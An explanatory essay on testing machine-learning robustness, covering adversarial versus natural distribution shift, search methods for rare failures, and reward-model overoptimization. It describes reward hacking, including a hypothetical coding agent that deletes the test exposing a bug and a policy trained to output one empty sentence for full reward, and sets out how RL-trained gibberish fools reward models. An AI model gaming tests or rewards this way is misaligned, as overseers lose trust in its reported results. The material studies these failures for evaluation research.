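### When adversarial training helps and when it hurts

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) traces much of the conflict between the two kinds of robustness to spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but don't determine it. For example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background. Adversarial training discourages a model from relying on features that a small alteration can reverse. If the background is harder to reverse than the shape of the bird, the model learns to rely on the background and then misclassifies waterbirds on land.

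Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training increased reliance on spurious features when it limited the total change across all features (the ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ norms). When it limited the change to each feature separately (the ℓ∞ norm), reliance increased only if the spurious feature had a larger scale than the real one.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out more precisely when each outcome occurs. In their model, a core feature always matches the label and a spurious feature matches it in a fraction ζ of the training examples, but only in half of the test examples. Each feature also has a separability,

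m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ,

which measures how far apart the two classes lie on that feature (μ) relative to the noise (Σ). The team trained a linear classifier, shifted every training example slightly in the direction that hurt the classifier most, and trained a second classifier on the shifted examples.

When the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature, shifts under either the ℓ₂ or the ℓ∞ norm could lower test accuracy. Shifts under the ℓ∞ norm raised accuracy when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. Standard adversarial training, which recomputes the shifts at every step, gave the same pattern. All the experiments used linear classifiers on synthetic data, and separability is hard to measure in real data, so a developer can't yet use the theory to predict whether adversarial training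 will help a particular image classifier.

Tests on real data have also given mixed results on whether adversarial training improves robustness to natural shifts, which is a separate problem from defending a system against realistic attackers. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compares 55 ImageNet models and reports a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models with the same architecture. However, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a gain for sound recordings.

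There is also a geometric reason not to use one kind of test in place of the other. An adversarial test searches for the nearest input that changes the model's answer, while a natural test measures how often real disturbances change it. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that the distance to the nearest such input is not a valid measure of robustness to natural disturbances. Suppose a fog forecast would change after a tiny error in the humidity reading or a large error in the temperature reading. If the humidity sensor is very precise and the thermometer is poor, the humidity error is the nearest failure but rarely happens. Scher and Trügler instead model the likely errors for each input and estimate the probability that they change the answer. Their method relies on random sampling and works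 only for inputs with few dimensions, so it can't yet replace benchmarks for images or text.

### Image-text models and language models

The biggest change since 2020 came from models that learn from pictures and captions on the web. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lost far less accuracy on most of these benchmarks than ImageNet-trained classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy. This fits Taori and colleagues' finding about diverse data, but training on web data also makes the benchmarks harder to interpret. A test set is shifted only relative to some training data, and CLIP's training data may already include drawings. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still uses ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches as its natural shifts, with the original ImageNet test set as the unshifted reference, even though CLIP did not learn from ImageNet's labels.

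Newer models may need different tests. Models that do well on everyday photographs may still do much worse on medical images, charts or screenshots, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) extends tests of natural distribution shift from classification to outlining objects and answering questions about images.

For language models, distribution shift can come from the users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses real prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts from one period, user group or place and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of a model fine-tuned on prompts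 from the same period, group or place as the test prompts.

| Difference between training and test prompts | Model lost | Model won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Different user group | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Different place | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate of 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the model lost, not a drop in accuracy. The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because the rival's training data also covered the earlier months, so the two models had learned from similar prompts. In the other two rows, some of the rival's advantage may come from training on prompts almost identical to those in the test, since heavy users often reused templates. The study is good evidence that a small model tuned for one group of users can serve a second group worse than a model tuned for the second group, but it is weaker evidence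 about large general-purpose models.

Text also changes as people edit it. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) asked eight open models questions about versions of Wikipedia passages from different dates. They checked that the edited passages still contained the answers and measured how closely each resembled the version in the model's training data. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.1% on the most similar passages and 12.5% on the least similar. People's accuracy did not consistently decline as similarity fell.

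A score of 12.5% is far below chance on yes-or-no questions, probably because the team removed every question the model could answer correctly without the passage. A model that repeats the answer it gave without the passage will then get almost everything wrong. The low score therefore suggests that the model often did this when the wording was unfamiliar. Scores fell much less on questions that required combining several facts. All eight models were small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters.

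For language models and agents, as for image classifiers, a good result on one kind of altered input is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of natural and artificial code rewrites showed that agents can have this problem.

### Shifts that have not happened yet

All these benchmarks use data from the past. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that a model could handle every shift in their collection and still fail on one they did not include. Even a familiar kind of shift can become more severe. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage under one degree of shift can disappear under a slightly stronger shift of the same type, and that large pre-trained models have this weakness too.

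A random test set is also likely to miss rare failures. If one photograph in a million causes a dangerous error, a random test set of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. Replaying recent conversations from a deployed system gives a larger and more current sample, but that sample still contains only what users have already done.

Past data are an especially poor predictor of performance when people change their behavior in response to the system. A benchmark made from KataGo's games before 2022 would have missed the ring attack almost entirely. A natural-shift benchmark can support the claim that a system will work on average while conditions stay close to those in the sample, but a claim that also covers rare events or opponents who adapt needs other evidence.

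## What a failure found by search shows

Testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample of past data, but the results are easy to misread. One constructed input can show that a system can fail, but not how often it will. A search that finds nothing may have been poorly done.

### Random, score-guided and gradient search

In random search, a tester takes an input that the system handles correctly, alters it at random many times and counts the failures. If 12 of 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph fool a classifier, the tester knows that this kind of noise causes errors about 0.1% of the time. If no copy fools it, the tester can rule out a high failure rate under that noise, but not failure altogether. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million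 random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in that system.

Score-guided search uses the system's answers to decide what to try next. For example, a program can change a few pixels, check whether the classifier's confidence in the right label went down, keep the change if it did, and repeat. Some versions need only the final label but use many more queries. A success shows that somebody without access to the model's internals could find the failure too. It doesn't show how often the system fails, because the program was looking for failures. If the program finds nothing, it may have run out of queries or reached a point where no small change lowers the confidence further. Carlini and colleagues add that the score-guided methods of 2019 did badly against models with randomized answers.

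Gradient search needs the model's weights. Training works out how the loss, a measure of error, would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Gradient search keeps the weights fixed, works out how the loss would change with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. For a photograph x with correct label y, it looks for

δ_adv = argmax L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

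which is the alteration δ that raises the loss L the most without exceeding the size ε. The permitted alterations form a small ball around x. PGD, the attack that Sheatsley and colleagues used on network records, stays within this ball by moving back to the edge whenever a step leaves it. Because adversarial training runs such a search inside every training step, the search is also called the inner maximisation.

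A successful search proves that there is an error within ε of x. This refutes a claim about every input in a set only if the set contains that error. For example, Carlini and colleagues consider a developer who claims robustness to changes with an ℓ₂ norm of up to 1.5. An error that requires a larger ℓ₂ change may show that the claim has little practical use, but the claim could still be true.

It is harder to know what to make of an unsuccessful gradient search, because finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable for most networks. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, express what testers can learn as a pair of bounds:

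worst result found by an attack ≤ true worst result ≤ limit proved by a certificate.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no input within a set distance of a given input does more damage than some limit. That limit is usually far above the damage that attacks find, and each certificate covers only the area around particular inputs. Most developers therefore rely on attacks, which give a lower bound on the worst possible damage, and a weak attack makes a system look more robust than it is.

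Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than reported. A common reason is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless for the search without removing the errors. Carlini described an extreme case in a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A defence published at a leading security conference had 92% accuracy on unaltered images, and its developers' own attack raised accuracy to about 100%. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

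Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can expose a broken search. Enlarging the ball should produce more failures, until the search succeeds on every input. Gradient search should also do better than score-guided search and random noise on nearly every input, since it uses more information. If it does worse, it is missing failures that the other methods find.

These checks work less well for language models. Text consists of separate tokens, so a program can't move gradually from one input to another, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. Schwinn and colleagues reported in early 2025 that automated attacks often failed even against undefended models and that people were still better at finding failures. Even attacks with no limit on what they could change took considerable manual effort, so testers could not use one to check that their search was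 working. An unsuccessful automated search is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

### How random errors predict the nearest error

Noise that fools a classifier is often easy to see, while gradient search can fool the same classifier with a change too small to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that both kinds of failure usually come from the same set of errors, and that the error rate in noise predicts how close the nearest error is to the original input.

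Take a correctly classified image x₀ and add Gaussian noise z, which changes each pixel value independently by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Assume that the noise never changes the correct label and that the classifier's errors fill a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary. Let d be the distance from x₀ to the boundary and w the direction straight towards it, as a vector of length 1. A noisy image is then an error when

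w·z ≥ d.

The left side is a weighted sum of independent normal variables. Because w has length 1, the sum is also normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate μ is therefore

μ = P(w·z ≥ d) = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away. The noise is much longer. Its squared length is the sum of n squared changes that average σ² each, so its length is close to σ√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise is typically about 388σ long. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. If the change needed to reach the nearest error is spread evenly over the image, each value moves by only 0.006σ.

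The difference arises because only the part of the noise along w brings the image closer to the boundary, and almost all of the noise points in other directions. A good gradient search moves straight along w.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a billion makes the nearest error less than three times as far away. If the system in Carlini and colleagues' example were a classifier of this kind, testing it on a million noisy copies would almost certainly reveal no errors, even though the nearest one was only 6σ away.

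Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several classifiers for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction. In one example, noise made an ImageNet model label a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" error was at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024. A prediction based on one wrong label can therefore greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

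The formula can fail completely if the errors do not roughly form a half-space. Suppose a classifier is wrong only when the noise is longer than about 390σ, which happens for 1% of noisy copies. For that error rate, the formula gives a distance of 2.33σ from the original image to the nearest error, but the actual distance is about 390σ.

A weaker result holds for any set of errors. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the error rate μ is below one half, the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The imaginary classifier satisfies this, since a typical noisy copy has a length of 388σ and so is only about 2σ from an error. But the inequality doesn't limit how far the clean image is from an error, and most adversarial tests start from the clean image.

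Ford and colleagues also found an exception. An adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits resisted small changes, apparently by learning to turn each pixel black or white. But it was less accurate on noisy images than an ordinarily trained model, scoring 78.2% against 96.9% at one level of Gaussian noise.

The link also doesn't hold for every kind of disturbance. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and most kinds of blur but reduced it from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe change of contrast. So a failure found near a clean image is a reason to test the system on noisy images, but not to expect failures in fog or poor light.

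### The argument that remote failures do not count

The case for ignoring a failure that will not occur in use can be set out in three premises:

1. A failure counts against a system only if it could easily happen where people use the system.
2. An input built to cause failure could not easily arise there by accident.
3. Nobody there is likely to supply such an input on purpose.

If all three are true, the failure does not count.

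Vandenburgh supports the first premise with a theory of knowledge. On this theory, a person knows something only if the belief is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Philosophers describe the ways things could have been as possible worlds, some closer to the actual world than others. Someone who looks at a stopped clock showing 8:14 may be right by luck, but in a nearby world where the time is 8:15, the same person would hold the same belief and be wrong. For a classifier that gives the answer c in the actual world w, the condition is that

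c is true in every world w′ with d(w, w′) < ε in which the classifier answers c.

Here d measures the distance between worlds, whereas in the similar-looking definition of adversarial robustness it measures the distance between images. These distances can be very different. Vandenburgh's example is a program that diagnoses Covid from chest x-rays. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to one side, many pixels would be different, although that world is very close to ours. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's x-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the program would receive the same pixels as it did for the Covid patient, although that world is remote from ours. So altered images that are close to the original are a poor guide to what could easily have happened.

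Vandenburgh suggests that a world counts as nearby if it is likely enough given the program's answer. Suppose the program mistakes SARS for Covid. Its Covid diagnoses can be safe where SARS is very rare, but none are safe in a hospital with many SARS patients, even the correct ones.

The safety condition is a sensible standard for deciding whether to believe one answer in one place. It is less suitable for deciding whether to release a system that millions of people will use, because a failure can be too unlikely to undermine any single answer and still happen many times across all the answers the system gives. The condition also leaves out how much harm a failure would do.

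The second premise is true of any exact image, whether it comes from a search or a camera, so the relevant probability is that of an input falling anywhere in the region that fails in the same way. If Ford and colleagues' half-space account holds, an error found by gradient search can be the nearest point of a region that noise of a given size reaches 1% of the time. If cameras in use produce noise of that size, the region is easy to reach by accident and the premise is false.

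Gilmer and colleagues provide the best support for the third premise. They examined the rules in more than fifty papers on defences, where an attacker typically receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, which is easier than designing a subtle sticker and works just as well in different light and from different angles.

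An attacker can also look for an unaltered image that the classifier already gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences against small changes lower accuracy on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues also tested a leading defence for handwritten digits against larger changes that left the digit readable. When the attack could alter the background freely, the classifier got every image wrong. When the team drew a line across each image at random, it took a median of six attempts to fool the classifier.

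Resistance to small changes is not enough for security, but failures under small changes can still matter. An attacker who can upload any image can also upload a slightly altered one, so any error caused by a small change is also an error on an input the attacker can use. Carlini and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that a model without robustness to small changes will almost certainly lack it under more realistic rules for attackers. The reasoning is weaker for a road sign, because an attacker can't control every pixel that reaches the car's camera.

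Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of their paper and argued in it that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on several models. A simple gradient attack picks one predictable alteration for each image. The altered images are a tiny share of all possible inputs, but an undefended model misclassifies most of them.

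Goodfellow's remedy is to estimate how often attackers will be present. Suppose that a defence costs c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacked ones. It reduces the total number of errors if attacks make up more than

c / (c + g)

of all inputs. For one defence in the paper, the threshold was 7.1%. That figure came from a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack that found more of the defended model's errors would raise it. The threshold also treats all errors as equally costly, which may be wrong if attackers choose the most damaging ones.

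The argument for dismissing a particular failure holds when the whole region of inputs around it is improbable, attackers have no access or no motive, and the failure reveals nothing about how the system handles other inputs.

### The argument that such failures reveal wrong features

Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for adversarial testing that do not depend on attackers. It allows a comparison between models and people, whose accuracy falls much less under small changes, and it helps estimate how a system will cope with unpredictable conditions. If a capable adversary can't make the system fail, chance is unlikely to do so either. This holds only for the conditions the adversary could create, so a car's vision system that passes a test of small pixel changes may still miss a sign that has blown over. An adversary's success also does not show that the system will fail by chance.

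The diagnostic argument is that the search succeeded because the model relies on the wrong feature, much as a classifier may identify a waterbird by the water behind it, and that the model may therefore also fail in use without an attacker.

The best-known evidence for the first step comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number, and they write the two possible labels as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

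E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an adversary has made the worst permitted change:

E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0,

where the minimum is over the permitted changes δ. A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. It helps on ordinary images, but a small change can reverse it.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, the team altered each training image slightly until a standard classifier gave it a different label, then replaced the correct label with that wrong one. A picture of a dog might now be labelled a cat, although a person would still see a dog. The team trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

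| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new classifiers must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps with real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial alterations work by changing features that really do predict the label. This would also explain why an alteration designed for one model often fools another, since models trained on similar data learn similar features.

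Part of this result has alternative explanations. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) shows that when the new labels are random, the alterations also carry faint traces of ordinary, robust features, which can account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. The last row of the table avoids most of this problem because the visible features there point to the wrong class and should lower the score.

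Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit flaws in one classifier and do not reflect any pattern in the data. They don't carry over to other models, and a new classifier can't learn anything useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. Finding a failure by search therefore does not show what caused it. If the same input also fools models that other people trained separately, a shared feature is the more likely cause.

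Researchers also disagree about whether these features should count as features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, requiring a feature to be useful across different training methods. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has room to keep separate. If that is right, a failure may reveal more about how the network stores information than about the photographs.

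The diagnostic argument has a bigger problem in its second step. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, the fragile features helped the model classify ordinary test photographs. These features look wrong to people, but they are reliable as long as new photographs resemble the old ones. They cause failures in use only if conditions change in a way that breaks their connection with the label, which the experiment did not test. Evidence from natural shifts is discouraging for the argument, since Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness on the re-collected ImageNet test set.

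Reliance on an irrelevant feature need not cause any failures at all. Vandenburgh gives a small example in which x and y are each 0 or 1 and a model has to report x. It computes

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. The value of z depends on y, which ought to be irrelevant, but the model is always right. If x is 0 then z is 0, and if x is 1 then z is at least 1.

The argument is much stronger when testers can identify the feature and show that it varies in use. Vandenburgh describes a Covid program that had learned to use the space above patients' shoulders, because the healthy and infected x-rays came from different collections. The program did worse when researchers tested it on composites of healthy lungs and backgrounds from Covid patients. These composites are good evidence about how the program will perform in a hospital, even though none would appear there, because patients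 do stand in different positions. Vandenburgh thinks that remote attacks are irrelevant to knowledge, but accepts such constructed inputs as a test of whether an answer is safe.

The company with the coding agent could investigate its forty-character string in a similar way. Its engineer could find the shortest part of the string that still makes the agent delete the test, then search the code the agent will have to read for that fragment or anything like it. If the fragment resembles something programmers write, the failure is likely to occur in use. If the agent fails only on the exact string and other models ignore it, the failure is more likely to be an isolated flaw.

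### What the focus on small changes achieved

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues defended research on small changes to inputs because a precise problem lets people measure progress, though they admitted that the rules were "highly limited" and didn't match real threats. Gilmer and colleagues had already noted that although researchers originally chose small changes as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to others, the best defences trained directly against the test and did not seem to work under different rules. Gilmer's team still thought that errors found by optimisation were worth removing, and suggested presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security.

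Carlini's later talk was more pessimistic. Researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made "very limited progress". The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had risen steadily until 2020 and then levelled off. At the earlier rate, it would have reached roughly 90% by the time of the talk. Carlini suggested that the problem may have been too hard, because the attacker knows everything about the model and can change any pixel. Schwinn and colleagues put more of the blame on poor evaluation, because attacks that already existed when a defence came out could often break it.

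The work produced reliable ways of finding failures in image classifiers. Carlini said it took about two days to determine whether a new image defence worked, but doubted that anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. Carlini also advised AI alignment researchers to avoid goals that require solving adversarial examples first.

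## Reward models and the policies trained on them

As a policy trains, high-scoring outputs become more common, including any that the reward model overrates. The inputs reachable for a reward model therefore depend on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training or selection pushes towards high scores.

Ordinary tests of reward models miss this effect. Developers usually take pairs of outputs from existing models and count how often the reward model gives the better one a higher score. A 95% result describes only the outputs tested, and training may then lead the policy to produce very different ones.

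### Picking the best of many outputs

The simplest kind of optimisation is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the invented software company uses this method with its coding agent. One candidate repair in 10,000 deletes the test that exposed the bug, and the reward model wrongly scores such repairs above all genuine ones. The company ends up with a bad repair whenever at least one appears among the n candidates, which has probability

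1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

With 10,000 candidates, this is about 63%. The reward model could still do very well in an ordinary test, because a random sample of 500 candidates has only a 5% chance of containing a bad repair.

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much optimisation has changed the distribution of a policy's outputs. If π₀ is the original policy and π the new one, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's outputs y. It is zero if both policies give every output the same probability.

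For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n, as long as no two outputs have the same score. Let u be the share of the original policy's outputs that score below the chosen one. For a single random output, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For the best of n, it has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so selection makes an output nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The average of log u under this density is −1/n, which gives

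KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Candidates | Chance of picking a bad repair | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.64% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 8.21 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 10.51 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones on its labels, and optimised outputs against the smaller ones. As the KL divergence grew, the large model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

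Reinforcement learning can reach much rarer outputs than best-of-n. Raising the probability of a group of outputs from p to 1 requires a KL divergence from the starting policy of at least log(1/p), whatever the method. That is 9.2 for one in 10,000 and 20.7 for one in a billion. Best-of-n would need about a billion candidates to find a one-in-a-billion error. Reinforcement learning may need far fewer if some intermediate outputs score a little better than usual, because each round of training makes higher-scoring outputs more likely to be sampled in the next.

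### Edits, gradient search and training on the same reward models

If training searches for errors in a reward model, a developer might hope to find them first with a search that takes less compute. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether this works. The paper studies three process reward models, which score every step of a solution to a maths problem. Two are Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and one is a Qwen model with 7 billion. To score a whole solution, the team used the last step's score for the Skywork models, which estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the lowest step score for the Qwen model, which is designed to detect the first mistake.

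In the first test, GPT-4o edited solutions or their questions in eight ways, and the team measured how the scores of the two larger models changed. Four of the edits kept the meaning, for example by rewording a step or making it longer. These changed scores by 0.04 or less on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other four should have lowered the scores sharply, but they often didn't:

| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
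|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues say the Skywork model is better at noticing a swapped question, but the other model did better on these averages. Both models missed many of the errors.

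The second test was a gradient search. The team took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and looked for one sequence of up to 100 tokens that would raise their average score when added to each one. They then added the same sequence to eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 contest.

| Reward model | 2024 solutions, before → after 100 tokens | 2025 solutions, before → after 100 tokens |
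|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The small Skywork model failed badly, the larger one much less, and the Qwen model appeared to resist the search completely.

In the third test, the team used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With the small Skywork model, the policy's reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mathematical mistakes.

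The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. A year's contest has 30 problems, so 3% is about one problem, and such a small policy could solve almost none of them before training either. The policy's collapse into a single empty sentence is much clearer evidence, because no sensible measure of a good solution would give that sentence full marks.

Gradient search correctly flagged a risk with the small Skywork model but gave a misleading result for the Qwen model, probably because the search and the training explored different inputs. The search could only add tokens to each flawed solution, so the flawed step remained and lowered the score, whereas the policy could leave that step out. The search was also weak, since the Qwen model gave the 2024 solutions a higher score with no added tokens. Two reward models are too few to estimate how often search and training agree, but the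 clear miss on the Qwen model shows that a reward model can be unsafe to train against even when a search of this kind fails.

The edits were also a poor guide to what training would do. To find out how the policy had raised its Skywork scores, the team reworded its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the maths. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained one, and 0.472 for the trained one after rewording. Wording therefore accounted for

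(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

of the gain. In the first test, rewording had changed the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. Some of the difference may come from the size of the model, but the first test also used ordinary solutions, and training had moved the policy towards solutions whose wording mattered far more.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

A language model might plausibly write the empty sentence. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) instead looked for high-scoring text that no person would mistake for an answer. They targeted a Llama-based reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark, and a similar model based on Qwen.

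They trained an attacking policy by reinforcement learning. The policy wrote an ordinary answer, a program replaced its tokens with others according to a fixed rule, and the reward model scored the resulting gibberish. One version of the program shuffled the vocabulary at random. The other decoded the policy's token numbers with a different model's tokeniser, the component that converts between text and numbered tokens. Training then adjusted the policy so that the gibberish scored higher. The attacker had access only to the scores, not to the reward model's weights.

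The team tested each attack on 100 prompts with eight responses each, and compared every response with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They also scored random sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Text | Llama-based model: mean score | Share beating GPT-5 | Qwen-based model: mean score | Share beating GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
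| Optimised, different tokeniser | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The Llama-based model gave 30.63 points to GPT-5's story and 43.75 to a string of repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages.

A developer who had tested the Llama-based model only on random tokens would have found no failures and might have concluded that it handles gibberish well. Random search is weak evidence here because high-scoring sequences are a tiny share of all possible ones. Even the shuffled text scored badly before training, with an average of −18.15, but about nine of the 800 responses already scored higher than GPT-5's answers, which gave reinforcement learning some high-scoring responses to reinforce.

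Response length also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the responses from the different-tokeniser attack on the Llama-based model, the average score stayed below GPT-5's average at every length up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to over 30 in the last 256 tokens. A test on shorter passages of the same gibberish would have missed the failure.

### Whether ordinary training could get there

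Zhang and colleagues made the search easier than ordinary training in two ways. The substitution meant that the policy's output was gibberish from the first attempt, whereas a policy with its normal tokeniser starts from fluent text. They also switched off the KL penalty, which developers usually subtract from the reward to keep a policy close to its starting point. With the penalty, training tries to maximise

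E[R(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where R(y) is the reward for output y and β is the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best on this objective gives each output a probability proportional to

π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose a group of overrated outputs has a small starting probability p and scores G points more than everything else. These outputs make up most of what the best policy produces if, roughly,

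G/β > log(1/p).

For an error that starts with a probability of one in 10,000, log(1/p) is 9.2. If β is 0.05, a reward gain of 0.46 is enough to make the error dominate, and a reward model that scores from 0 to 1 can easily be wrong by that much. A KL penalty of this strength might therefore not have prevented the empty sentence.

The gibberish's best average was 26.3 points above GPT-5's, so by the same formula and with the same β, it would dominate unless its starting probability were below about 10⁻²²⁸. A passage with 46 tokens that each have a one in 100,000 chance falls below that, and long gibberish could contain many more such tokens. But much of it is repetition, which language models predict easily, and many different strings might score equally well. The comparison also depends on the scale of the rewards, which developers often adjust. So the penalty may or may not outweigh the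 extra reward for such text.

A bigger obstacle is that reinforcement learning trains the policy only on outputs it produces. Text with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ will never turn up in a training run, however well it would score. Training would have to approach it through a series of more likely outputs, each scoring better than the last. The low scores of the shortened responses suggest that a policy that produced a little of this gibberish would often lose reward and move back towards normal text.

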